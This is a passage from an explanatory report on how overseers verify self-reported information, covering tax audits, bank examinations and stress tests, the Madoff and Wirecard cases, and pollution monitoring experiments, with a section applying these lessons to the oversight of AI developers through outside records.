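The notice was about revenue, so firms corrected revenue and moved the misstatement to costs, a displacement from one line of the return to another. Firms could amend their returns without sending any documents, so a broader request, such as one for invoices for every new cost, could have helped. But the authority still would have needed a way to tell real invoices from false ones, and outside records covered only part of the firms' costs. Its staff had begun following up with in-person audits, which were slow and expensive.

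Weak enforcement lost more money than either the narrow request or the missing records. If every firm in the 2009 and 2010 rounds had matched the outside figure and changed nothing else, tax collection would have risen by $193 million. The firms that did amend accounted for only about $23 million of that, and the costs they added reduced the gain to about $2 million. Firms that did not answer therefore accounted for far more of the lost revenue than firms that invented costs.

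Carrillo and colleagues suggest that governments consider allowing only deductions that are easy to verify. That would keep the requests fixed and remove the hard-to-verify deductions to which firms had moved their misstatements.

### What random audits missed at the top

Choosing taxpayers at random doesn't help the auditor find what those taxpayers have hidden. In a paper that first appeared in 2021, Guyton and colleagues examined 105,167 random audits of US individual returns for tax years 2006 to 2013. Auditors found that people across most of the income distribution had failed to report 4% to 5% of their income. Among the top 0.01%, auditors found that 0.6% of income had gone unreported.

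Other IRS data suggest that the richest Americans were not simply more honest. In an average year, the IRS also audited 17% of the top 0.01% because it suspected errors or had other reasons to choose them. Those audits alone led the IRS to recommend $967 million a year in additional tax, at least 1.2% of the tax the whole group owed. The random audits implied that the group had evaded less than 0.05%. Sampling error could explain this gap only if the 83% who were not audited had evaded very little.

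Guyton and colleagues studied two ways of hiding income, and the random audits failed on each for a different reason. One was keeping money in a foreign bank account. Americans with more than $10,000 abroad must declare it, but the random audits did not specifically check whether they had until tax year 2009, when the IRS added the question. The economists found 41 people who were audited under the new procedure and later declared an account in a tax haven for the first time. The auditors had flagged fewer than five of them. The sample is small, and it leaves out anyone whom an audit had already persuaded to comply. But detection was also rare in the full set of random audits, so adding the question achieved little while the bank's records stayed abroad.

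The IRS obtained those records by other means. From 2008, the US government took legal action against particular foreign banks, which handed over the records of American customers. One of its most effective tools was the "John Doe" summons, which demands records about taxpayers whom the IRS can't yet name. The IRS also offered protection from criminal prosecution to people who came forward and paid penalties, and more than 50,000 did so between 2009 and 2015. In 2010, Congress passed a law on reporting by foreign banks. It took effect in 2014 as a fixed rule that made routine the kind of records an open investigation had already obtained from some banks.

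The other way was to hide income inside a private business. Partnerships and many small corporations, known as S corporations, pay no corporate income tax. Instead, the owners report the profit on their own returns, and the business sends each owner and the IRS a form showing that owner's share. The owner may control the business that issues this form, even though it looks like an outside record. In 2017, two-thirds of S corporations had a single shareholder.

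During the random audits, examiners usually compared the owner's return with the form and did not open the books of the business. They found that owners had failed to report about 5% of such income, compared with 37% for sole proprietors, whose books the examiners did open. In a separate program for tax years 2003 and 2004, the IRS audited 4,515 S corporations directly and found that they had failed to report 19.5% of their net income.

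In this case the evidence existed in the United States and the IRS had the power to request it, but the audit procedure covered only the individual's return, partly because tracing income through layers of partnerships takes specialists and many hours. A broader power would have changed little without more staff. Even the direct audits may have missed some evasion. They found that large S corporations with owners in the top 0.1% had hidden only about 5% of their income, but later disclosures showed that such owners were unusually likely to use an insurance scheme the IRS considers abusive.

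Auditors also differ in how much they find. The IRS estimates how much they would find if all were as good as the best. This method assumes that the IRS assigns cases more or less at random and that the best auditors miss nothing. Using it, Guyton and colleagues estimate that Americans failed to report 10.7% of their income, of which the audits detected 3.8 percentage points. Better auditors could therefore have found much of the ordinary evasion, but Guyton and colleagues doubt that even the best would have found most foreign accounts.

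It is uncertain how much income the top earners hide. Without foreign accounts and private businesses, the economists estimate that the top 1% fails to report 12.4% of its income. Including them raises the figure to 17.1%, with a range of 14.1% to 21.8% depending on the assumptions. Guyton and colleagues put it above 20% in the 2021 version. They attribute the pattern to the fixed cost of concealment. Setting up a shell company may not be worth the expense for someone hiding $5,000, but the cost is trivial for someone hiding $5 million. If audits don't detect the concealment, auditing the rich more often makes concealment more attractive.

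### Who could report on an AI developer

An AI developer is in much the same position as a sole proprietor, because it holds most of the evidence about its models and few outsiders file reports on it. But some outsiders have useful records, which an overseer could obtain by law, by contract or with their consent.

| Outsider | What its records could confirm | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | How much computing the developer rented, and when | Work on the developer's own machines, and the purpose of the work |
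| Chip seller or electricity supplier | Roughly how much computing the developer could run itself | How it used that capacity |
| Customer | The answers a model gave, and any complaints | Internal models that no customer used |
| Victim of an incident | When and how the harm happened | Near misses, and harm that nobody noticed or traced to the model |

Cloud bills come closest to a wage report. A provider wants payment for all the hours a developer uses, so it has little reason to underreport them. An overseer could compare the bills with the developer's list of training runs and look for computing that the list doesn't explain, much as the IRS uses information returns to find people who filed nothing. The comparison would be less exact than with wages, which have their own line on a tax return, because a bill in chip-hours doesn't show which model the chips were used for. The developer could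 attribute the unexplained hours to "research experiments", which would be as hard to check as the administrative costs in Ecuador.

A cloud provider's report deserves less trust if the provider owns part of the developer or depends on it for much of its revenue, just as a tax form deserves less trust when a business issues it to its own owner. A developer that builds its own data centres would produce no cloud bills for the work it does there, so relying only on cloud providers' reports might encourage developers to move sensitive work in-house.

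Customers can help detect falsification. A business that uses a model may keep its own copies of what the model wrote, and an overseer could compare some of them with the transcripts the developer supplies. A developer that altered its transcripts would have to do so without knowing which customers the overseer had asked. However, customers lack the incentive that a tax deduction gives businesses to report their payments, and many would worry about revealing information about their own business. A rule would probably have to require customers to keep copies and specify which ones the overseer could request.

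Victims' records could start a for-cause inquiry. If an AI agent broke into a company's network, the company may have logs showing the time and the route, and the overseer could ask the developer for records of everything its agents did in those hours. The victim's logs would not show how often similar agents had tried and failed elsewhere.

The overseer should generally ask for the developer's account before revealing the outside figure. Many Ecuadorian firms copied the tax authority's number when they saw it, and a developer that sees the cloud bill first can write a list of training runs that adds up to the right total. If the developer has to answer first, the overseer can use a mismatch to decide where to look next.

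Outsiders have no copy of some of the most important evidence. Unpublished safety tests, experiments on internal models and staff discussions of known risks may leave no record outside the company unless a contractor took part. An overseer can learn about them only by examining the company itself, just as the Danish auditors examined taxpayers to check self-reported income. The overseer needs staff with the time and expertise to do that.

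## Open access to books and known stress tests in financial supervision

Bank examiners see more of the evidence that exists only inside a company than almost any other overseer does. Supervisors also judge the same banks in two narrower ways, through capital rules that rely on the banks' own risk estimates and through a yearly stress test whose contents the banks partly know in advance.

### What bank examiners can see and do

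The US statute that lets examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs also covers the bank's affiliates. According to the text the Federal Reserve publishes, examiners can question an affiliate's officers, directors, employees and agents under oath. A bank therefore can't keep a bad loan from examiners by moving it to a sister company. In the random tax audits, by contrast, examiners usually didn't extend their examination to the owner's business.

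At the largest banks, teams of examiners work on site all year. They read internal reports, sample loan files, interview risk managers and ask for more information when an answer looks odd. A manager who has prepared for questions about mortgages may have to explain why a trading desk broke its limits.

The findings are confidential. Examiners rate each bank from 1 to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market prices, and the bank may not publish the rating. They also give the bank a list of "matters requiring attention". Few of these matters reach a court. The bank usually promises to fix them, because a poor rating can raise its deposit insurance premiums and stop it from buying other banks. The statute also lets the Comptroller publish a national bank's examination report, after giving 90 days' notice, if the bank has not satisfied the Comptroller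 within 120 days of receiving recommendations.

Confidentiality makes it easier for a bank to be frank with examiners, and it helps keep bad ratings from leaking, which could start a run on the bank's deposits. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from seeing when examiners are slow to act. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had, according to the Federal Reserve's review that year. Examiners had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses but had not forced it to fix them.

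### Risk estimates that the banks write

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The international Basel rules once required about €8 of capital for every €100 lent to a company, however safe the company was. From 2007, a revised version let large banks estimate each borrower's probability of default, and a published formula turned that estimate into a capital requirement. Supervisors had to approve the model a bank used for these estimates before the bank could use it.

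A bank needs less capital if it estimates a lower chance of default. With the formula's standard settings, €100 million of company loans with a 1% chance of default needed about €7.4 million of capital. If the bank put the chance at 0.5%, it needed only €5.6 million.

German banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, which let economists compare loans under the old and new rules. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) found in *The limits of model-based regulation* that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. In a 2014 version of the paper, they found that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' estimates. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often than other loans, yet required less capital. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that their loan officers knew about the extra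 risk.

Supervisors could inspect these models, but a low estimate is hard to prove wrong. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loans, estimates a 1% chance of default on each, and sees 15 defaults instead of the expected 10. If the estimate were correct and defaults were independent, 15 or more would still occur in about one year out of twelve. In a recession many borrowers default together, so a bad year is even weaker evidence that the estimate was too low. Behn and his co-authors could see the pattern because they had data on many loans from many banks.

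In a research brief on the same work, Behn, Haselmann and Vig argue for simpler and more transparent rules. A bank can't reduce a flat capital charge of €8 by underestimating risk. But because the charge doesn't measure risk at all, loans to the riskiest companies require no more capital than loans to safe ones. This gives the bank a reason to lend to the riskiest companies, which pay the most interest.

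### What a bank gains from knowing the test

In a stress test, the supervisor makes its own estimate of a bank's losses. Each year the Federal Reserve, or Fed, describes a hypothetical severe recession with 28 economic variables, such as unemployment and house prices. It feeds these variables and each large bank's data into 21 models to project how much capital the bank would lose over nine quarters.

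Since 2020, the stress test result has set part of a bank's capital requirement, called the stress capital buffer. The buffer equals the projected fall in the bank's capital ratio plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5%. The ratio is capital divided by risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones. If a bank's ratio would fall from 12% to 9% and its planned dividends equal 0.6% of risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.6%.

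Suppose the bank believes that two kinds of loan would each lose 6% in a recession, while the Fed's model predicts 6% for the first kind and only 4% for the second. If the bank knows the model's predictions, it can shift $50 billion from the first kind to the second. Its projected losses fall by $1 billion, although its real risk is unchanged. With $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, its buffer shrinks by 0.2 percentage points, and it can pay the $1 billion to its shareholders. This is displacement, since the risk moves to loans whose losses the model underestimates. If other banks see the same model and make the same shift, they will all be exposed to the same kind of loan.

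A bank that knows the date of the test can also sell risky positions just before the Fed records its holdings and buy them back afterwards, a practice supervisors call window dressing.

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) shows that secrecy also has a drawback. In its model, banks game a test they know, but when they don't know the test, they may avoid investments that would benefit society because they fear failing.

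An example with invented numbers shows both effects. A bank fails the test if it holds more than a certain amount of a new kind of loan. The limit is either $10 billion or $30 billion, and the bank considers the two equally likely. The loans earn 2%, and failing costs the bank $1 billion. If it holds $10 billion, it is certain to pass and earns $200 million. If it holds $30 billion, it earns $600 million but has an even chance of failing, so its average gain is $100 million. It therefore holds $10 billion.

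If the supervisor reveals the limit, the bank lends right up to it. With a limit of $30 billion, the bank makes an extra $20 billion of loans. These are sound and benefit the economy if the model is right, but the bank shouldn't have made them if the model underestimated the risk.

The supervisor could keep the model secret and make the test easier. If the possible limits were $20 billion and $40 billion, the cautious bank would hold $20 billion. Leitner and Williams find that this can solve the underinvestment problem, but that some disclosure may still be best, for example when banks have a high appetite for risk. In the original example, with possible limits of $10 billion and $30 billion, a bank that earned 4% on the loans would hold $30 billion despite the secrecy and fail half the time. Telling it the limit would at least keep it to $10 billion when that was the limit. Disclosure also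 does less harm when a shortage of capital does little damage.

### The Federal Reserve publishes its models

The Fed used to disclose only part of its stress-test method. Until 2018 it described its models in broad terms, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a blog post on Leitner and Williams's work. From 2019 it also published some equations and key variables, along with the models' predictions for hypothetical loan portfolios.

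Banks wanted the Fed to disclose more about its stress tests. Covas (2024), of the Bank Policy Institute, which large banks support, told Congress that the tests' models and scenarios play a significant role in setting capital requirements. In December 2024 the institute and other business groups sued the Fed, arguing that a law on how agencies make rules required it to publish both for comment. The day before, the Fed had announced that it would propose to do so.

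In October 2025, the Fed proposed to publish every equation, variable and coefficient in its stress-test models and to ask for comments on the scenarios each year, according to a staff memo by Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*. It would also invite comments on any model change that moved one bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points or more, or moved the banks' ratios by an average of 0.1 points. If staff discovered that banks were crowding into loans whose losses a model underestimated, they would normally have to publish the correction and answer comments before using it.

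The scenarios also became easier to predict. For example, one variable is the extra interest that companies with a middling credit rating pay compared with the US government. Under the guide in the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), this would rise to between 5 and 6 percentage points in the imagined recession, or by 1 point if that took it higher. The Fed considered always using 6 points, which would have left it less discretion, but decided this could be too harsh during a real downturn. In Mondo Visione's *Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios Improve Transparency* (2025), bank associations welcomed the published scenarios but raised questions about the remaining discretion.

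Some parts of the plan make the tests harder to game. The Fed proposed to test each bank's balance sheet as it stood on September 30 and publish the draft scenario around October 15. Banks would see the scenario too late to rearrange their balance sheets for it, although they could still prepare for the published models all year. For banks with large trading businesses, the Fed also applies a sudden market shock to the positions they held on one chosen date. It proposed to pick that date from a full year instead of a five-month window, so a bank trying to look safe on that date would have to keep up the appearance all year.

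An overseer of AI could follow this order. If a developer had to deposit a copy of a model before the overseer announced a safety test, the developer could not train that copy to pass the test.

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, defended the proposals as a matter of due process. In a Federal Reserve press release (2025), she said capital requirements should not be "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny". The Fed also expected academics and analysts to find errors in the models, and banks to plan their lending better once they could predict their requirements. The Bank Policy Institute called concerns about gaming "misplaced or significantly overstated". Banks do face practical limits on gaming the tests, since many loans are slow to sell and a bank can't easily swap its mortgage customers for corporate ones.

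Michael Barr, a Fed governor, voted against the proposals. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr 2025), he predicted that banks would shift to assets whose risks the models underestimate. He also expected them to object only to models that were too harsh, so that their comments would push requirements down. He feared that banks would neglect their own risk models and copy the Fed's. The Fed listed this "model monoculture" among the drawbacks, along with slower model updates, but Barr pointed out that it had not tried to estimate how much gaming would lower capital.

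Barr and the Fed also disagreed about the changes to the models. He said the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in 2024 or 2025. The Fed expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely on banks' own estimates of some income and expenses, which would reward optimistic estimates. Behn and his co-authors found the same incentive in Germany.

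In an April 2026 letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators accused the Fed of giving banks the "answer key". They quoted the Fed's own warning, in a legal brief against the banks' lawsuit, that full disclosure would let firms change their results without materially changing their risk. The senators also cited the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two mortgage companies that the government rescued in 2008. The law required their regulator to disclose its models and scenarios in full, and both companies kept passing the test.

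That case is weaker evidence of gaming than the senators imply. *The failure of supervisory stress testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) examined how the test handled 30-year fixed-rate mortgages and found two main faults. The regulator never updated the model or its parameters while the rule was in force, and the test assumed too mild a fall in house prices. A secret model could have had both faults. The case better supports Barr's worry that public comment will make the tests stagnate.

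Barr saw this happening by February 2026. The Fed had decided to keep each bank's existing buffer until 2027, when it could use models that took account of public comments. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), Barr objected that this froze the buffers at outdated levels. The freeze also meant that banks had little to gain from gaming the 2026 test, although they had seen its draft scenario the previous October. In the June test results, the banks' combined capital fell by less than in any test since the 2020 reform, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026). A relatively mild scenario could explain the smaller fall without any gaming.

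On September 30, 2026, the Fed adopted the changes by six votes to one, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). Barr again voted against. The final rules closely follow the proposals, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (Bao, 2026), on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The Fed will now apply two market shocks a year to banks with large trading businesses and count the one that causes the larger loss. From 2028 it will average each bank's results over two years. It expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in requirements by about half. Because of the averaging, a bank that takes on more risk will at first see only half the effect on its buffer.

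Some critics would stop using the test to set capital. Tarullo (2024), a former Fed governor, asked whether it should keep that role now that it has become so routine and predictable. Barr would raise the minimum requirements and make the tests nonbinding, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. The banks' case for due process would then be much weaker, because a surprising scenario could prompt questions from examiners without directly raising a bank's capital requirement.

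### Narrower examinations

The Fed has also changed what examiners look for. Its *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, published in November 2025, tells them to concentrate on material financial risks and avoid spending too much attention on a bank's processes and documentation. It also says that if a bank's internal audit department is good enough, examiners should generally rely on its finding that the bank has fixed a problem. The statement didn't need the public comment period that the stress-test rules went through, because it is an instruction to the Fed's own staff. In October 2025, Bowman told staff that she planned to cut the Fed's supervision division in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026.

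Supporters can point to Silicon Valley Bank, where examiners produced many findings about governance while the bank built up a huge exposure to rising interest rates. Examiners have limited time, and a long list of minor findings can draw attention away from the one that matters. But poor management often shows up in a bank's procedures before it shows up in losses, and by the time a risk is clearly material, it may be too late to fix. *Fed's Barr* (Campbell, 2026) reports a June 2026 speech in which Barr warned that lower capital requirements and lighter supervision could produce a credit "sugar high" and excessive risk-taking.

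The examiners' legal powers have not changed, but a bank can more easily guess which subjects they will leave alone, and it will more often check its own repairs.

### Why examiners missed Madoff's fraud

Bernard Madoff ran a respected stockbroking firm in New York and a fraudulent investment business. He told clients that he bought shares in large American companies and used options to limit losses. In fact, he paid withdrawals out of other clients' deposits. When he confessed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, nearly all of it fictitious.

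The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers and investment advisers, could inspect the books of Bernard Madoff's firm and demand explanations. Its inspector general reviewed the SEC's handling of the case in *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009), also known as OIG-509. Between 1992 and 2008, the SEC received six substantial complaints about Madoff and carried out three examinations and two investigations. None of these inquiries established whether the trades he reported had taken place.

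Records at the Depository Trust Company offered an easy way to check whether Madoff held the shares he reported to clients. Brokers hold most American shares through this central depository, so his clients' shares should have appeared in his account there. At the end of January 2005, one client fund's statements showed about $2.5 billion of large-company shares, but the depository's records showed less than $18 million in Madoff's account.

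In 1992 the SEC was investigating two accountants who had raised money from the public and passed it to Madoff. Examiners looked at depository records, but they got their copies from Madoff, who had a strong motive to falsify them. His staff later had software for falsifying such records, and in 2014 a jury convicted two of his programmers for their part in producing false records.

The SEC had a second chance to uncover Madoff's fraud in 2003, when a hedge fund manager sent it a detailed complaint. The examiners in Washington could have looked into anything the complaint raised, but they concentrated on whether Madoff was trading ahead of his customers' orders, a subject they knew well. They drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulatory body for independent data on his trades, but never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review. An expert hired by the inspector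 general concluded that the reply would have exposed the fraud.

Examiners in New York opened their own examination in 2005 without knowing about the one in Washington. They learned of it from Madoff. He changed his answers when they pressed him. They requested records from a bank through which he claimed to trade, and the bank replied that it had no transactions for the period. The examiner who received the reply didn't follow up.

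Later that year Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who had already complained twice, sent the SEC a long list of reasons to think that Madoff was running the world's largest Ponzi scheme. Enforcement lawyers took Madoff's testimony in May 2006, and he gave them his account number at the depository. He later told the inspector general that he had expected them to call the depository the following Monday and discover the fraud. They didn't check his holdings there, and the SEC formally closed the case in January 2008.

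The examiners had leads, legal powers and, in the end, the account number. But they lacked the expertise to recognise what mattered, and they kept asking Madoff for evidence that only someone else could reliably supply. A short fixed list would have worked better if it had required them to confirm the shares with the depository. The SEC moved partly in that direction in December 2009, when it required many advisers who control their clients' assets to undergo an annual surprise check by an independent accountant. The advisers know that the accountant will confirm the assets, but they don't know the date in advance.

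### Wirecard and the panel that needed cooperation

Wirecard, a German company that processed card payments, joined the country's main share index in 2018. It reported large profits from business that partner firms in Asia and the Middle East supposedly handled on its behalf. Wirecard said much of the money sat in trust accounts, first in Singapore and later in the Philippines. By the end of 2019, these accounts supposedly held €1.9 billion.

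Germany had checked listed companies' accounts in two stages since 2005. A private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, examined them first, with about 15 staff for the whole country. Companies could refuse to cooperate, and the panel could not search their offices or compel anyone to speak. The state regulator, BaFin, had stronger powers, but it could generally take over only if a company refused to cooperate or rejected the panel's findings, or if BaFin seriously doubted the panel's work.

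In January 2019 the *Financial Times* reported suspicions of forged contracts at Wirecard's Singapore office. In February BaFin asked the panel to examine the company's accounts for the first half of 2018. It also banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares for two months and filed a criminal complaint against the newspaper's journalists, whom it suspected of market manipulation.

The panel had still not reported 16 months later. A company can delay such an examination by cooperating slowly, whereas refusing would bring in the regulator. The European Securities and Markets Authority reviewed the case in 2020 and found that confidentiality rules had also kept BaFin from learning enough about the panel's work to judge whether to take over.

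Wirecard's auditor, EY, didn't need any of these powers to check the company's bank balances. An auditor can ask a client's bank to confirm a balance and can refuse to approve the accounts if the bank doesn't answer. The *Financial Times* reported that for several years EY relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee without getting confirmation directly from the bank in Singapore. Wirecard commissioned a special audit from EY's competitor KPMG to answer its critics, and in April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify the partner business. In June, two Philippine banks said that the documents showing Wirecard's balances with them were false. Wirecard admitted that the €1.9 billion probably did not exist and filed for insolvency on June 25.

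Germany's 2021 Act to Strengthen Financial Market Integrity abolished the two-stage system, and since January 2022 BaFin has examined companies' accounts itself. It can order forensic audits, demand information from third parties, question people and, with a court's permission, search premises and seize evidence. Companies can no longer delay an examination by cooperating slowly with a panel that has no powers.

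The new law would have helped less with BaFin's judgement in 2019, when it treated the journalists as suspects, or with getting evidence from abroad. German law doesn't bind a bank in Manila, so BaFin would probably have needed help from the Philippine authorities, whereas EY could get an answer by having its client authorise the bank to reply.

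## Field experiments on giving inspectors discretion

Madoff and Wirecard were single cases that nobody can rerun with a different overseer. To learn what a rule does on average, economists have compared hundreds of plants, audits or monitoring sites under different rules. The best of these studies come from pollution control and tax.

### Air monitors with a published calendar

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits fine particles in outdoor air. If a county's readings are too high, its factories face stricter permits and more inspections, and its government can lose federal money for roads. Monitoring is expensive because staff have to collect filters and send them to a laboratory, so many sites measure particles only one day in six. The EPA publishes the calendar of monitoring days before the year begins.

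*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used a NASA satellite, which measures haze at about 10:30 each morning, to track air pollution near sites that were monitored only one day in six. Near 1,193 sites in 563 counties, pollution between 2001 and 2013 was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored days.

Nobody randomised the monitoring schedule, but very little else that affects air quality follows a six-day cycle. Zou found no gap where nobody had a reason to time pollution around the schedule, either near monitors that ran every day or near more than 800 monitors for pollutants without a legal limit. After one-in-six-day sites shut down, the gap around them disappeared.

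A gap of 1.6%, though small, could decide whether a county near the limit passed or failed. One limit at the time was an average of 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre over three years. If pollution at ground level followed the satellite's pattern, a county with a true average of 15.1 would have reported about 14.9. Counties near the limit also seem to have tried harder. The gap exceeded 7% when the previous month's average was above 15, and there was no gap when it was far below 15.

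After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days it had monitored and barely changed on other days. This suggests that polluters had been cutting back on monitored days without polluting more on other days to compensate, much like the company in the 20-place example that complied only in the announced weeks.

Local governments probably contributed to the gap through the public warnings they issue when the air is bad, which ask people to drive less and save energy. They were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day, but that difference amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou studied, so warnings can't explain the whole gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood product manufacturers, which often run well below capacity and can easily choose when to produce. Coal power plants often run around the clock, so shifting their production would be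 much harder.

At sites that measured one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Doubling the number of days might therefore remove most of the gaming, but the EPA often uses the more frequent schedules in dirtier places, so the two groups of sites differ in other ways. Zou is cautious about random dates because staff need notice to do the field work, and if the EPA gave local governments a secret calendar for the year, those governments might share it with polluters.

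Daily monitoring can be gamed in another way, because local governments run the monitors and can switch them off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors tended to shut down when the local government forecast bad air. They studied more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

### Auditors whom the plant hires

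Auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat also arranged their visits in advance, but their reports had a worse problem. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures a set list of pollutants and reports to the state's pollution regulator in a standard format. Among other safeguards, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw its licence for false reports.

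Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these safeguards had largely failed. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the measurements alone would typically have cost much more, so some auditors were probably not taking them. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for one air pollutant, but when independent engineers measured it at the same plants, they found that 59% were over.

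The experiment covered 473 plants, and the economists randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more.

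Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the new system.

The comparison also shows that most of the difference between the auditors' and engineers' readings came from false reporting, not from plants cleaning up briefly for the audit. Plants in both groups knew the audit date, so they could have run their filters for the auditor and turned them off before the engineers came. Yet most of the difference disappeared under the new system.

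About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary between plants. A few very dirty plants in the other group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the economists cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because mainly the dirtiest plants cleaned up.

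Plants with the highest readings had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in under 10% of cases when its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, and in over 70% when the reading was more than ten times the limit.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. For example, an auditor with a higher fee and no risk of a repeat measurement could keep the money without reporting accurately. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus helped, but the economists did not randomise it separately. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

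The effect might fade if plants had time to win over their new auditors. In China, outside companies run air monitoring stations in cities where they have no earlier ties. According to *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, some cities then sign other contracts with the company assigned to them, and those cities' pollution figures drop around the time of signing. Random assignment stops a city from choosing its monitor, but the city may still be able to pay the monitor afterwards.

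### Twice as many inspections

The regulator in Gujarat also sends its own inspectors and decides which plants they visit. In a second experiment, run alongside the first, the same economists added inspections at a randomly chosen half of 960 plants. The year before, the average plant had received about 1.2 inspections, and roughly 40% of plants had received fewer than the rules required.

The extra visits roughly doubled the inspection rate, but pollution fell only slightly. Some plants that would have been just over the limit moved just under it, but Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report in their *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* that this rise in compliance was significant only at the lenient 10% level. They also sent some plants a letter reminding them of the limits, but it had no detectable effect.

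Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, a summary by the same economists, explains that most plants had installed the filters and treatment systems the regulator required, and that these worked well when plants used them. But the regulator seldom punished moderate violations, so a typical plant faced little risk of punishment even if inspected daily. The extra visits found many more plants polluting at one or two times the limit but no additional plants at five or ten times, because inspectors were already visiting the worst polluters often.

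Most plants in Gujarat, unlike the company that repaired all 20 places under random checks, faced an expected fine close to zero, and doubling the number of checks could not raise it much.

The economists then estimated the value of the regulator's own choice of plants. They first used its files to reconstruct its dealings with each plant. At one plant, inspectors visited in September 2008 and the regulator ordered it to close the following January. The plant installed new equipment within weeks, but after two more inspections the regulator ordered it to close again. The plant then changed its production process, and the regulator withdrew the order in June 2009.

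The records show how often a bad reading led to a warning or a closure. The economists built a model in which each plant weighs the cost of reducing pollution against the penalties it expects. They used the experiment to learn how plants respond to extra visits unrelated to the regulator's suspicions. They assumed that officials treated the same reading in the same way for treatment and control plants. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which reports came from the treatment group, and statistical tests found no sign that they handled the two groups differently.

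In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) used this model to simulate the same number of inspections under different ways of choosing plants. They estimate that inspections the regulator targets reduce pollution three times as much as random ones. The regulator concentrated its inspections on the plants it expected to be the dirtiest, which might receive ten a year, while half the plants received less than one.

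But they describe the regulator's information as poor. An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose 10 plants out of 100 pollute so heavily that the regulator would punish them. Thirty random visits would reach three of them on average. If the regulator chose the 30 plants itself and was right only 30% of the time, it would reach nine, three times as many. The other 21 visits would go to plants it would not punish.

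The threefold advantage comes from a simulation, and no experiment has directly compared targeted and random inspections in Gujarat. The advantage also depends on how the regulator punishes plants. If plants paid a modest charge for every unit of pollution, as Microeconomic Insights suggests they could, a visit to an ordinary plant would matter more and the advantage of targeting would shrink. Continuous monitors would also help because they could send the regulator readings all year, whereas inspectors currently judge a whole year from a couple of visits of about half an hour each.

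### Tax inspectors against an algorithm

An experiment in Senegal more directly compared two ways of choosing whom to audit. Tax inspectors there have wide discretion over which firms to audit. *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas 2018) explains that this lets them use knowledge that isn't in the tax files, at the risk of misjudgement, bias and corruption. An inspector may know, for example, that a shop with low reported sales is always full.

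*Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, studies one year's tax audit programme, in which inspectors chose half the cases and an algorithm chose the other half by scoring firms' risk of evasion from newly digitised tax data. The inspectors did better. The tax office was 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the algorithm chose, and those audits detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective. Another version of the paper reports that the algorithm's audits were 18 points less likely to be carried out and detected 89% less evasion, and that using the algorithm didn't reduce corruption.

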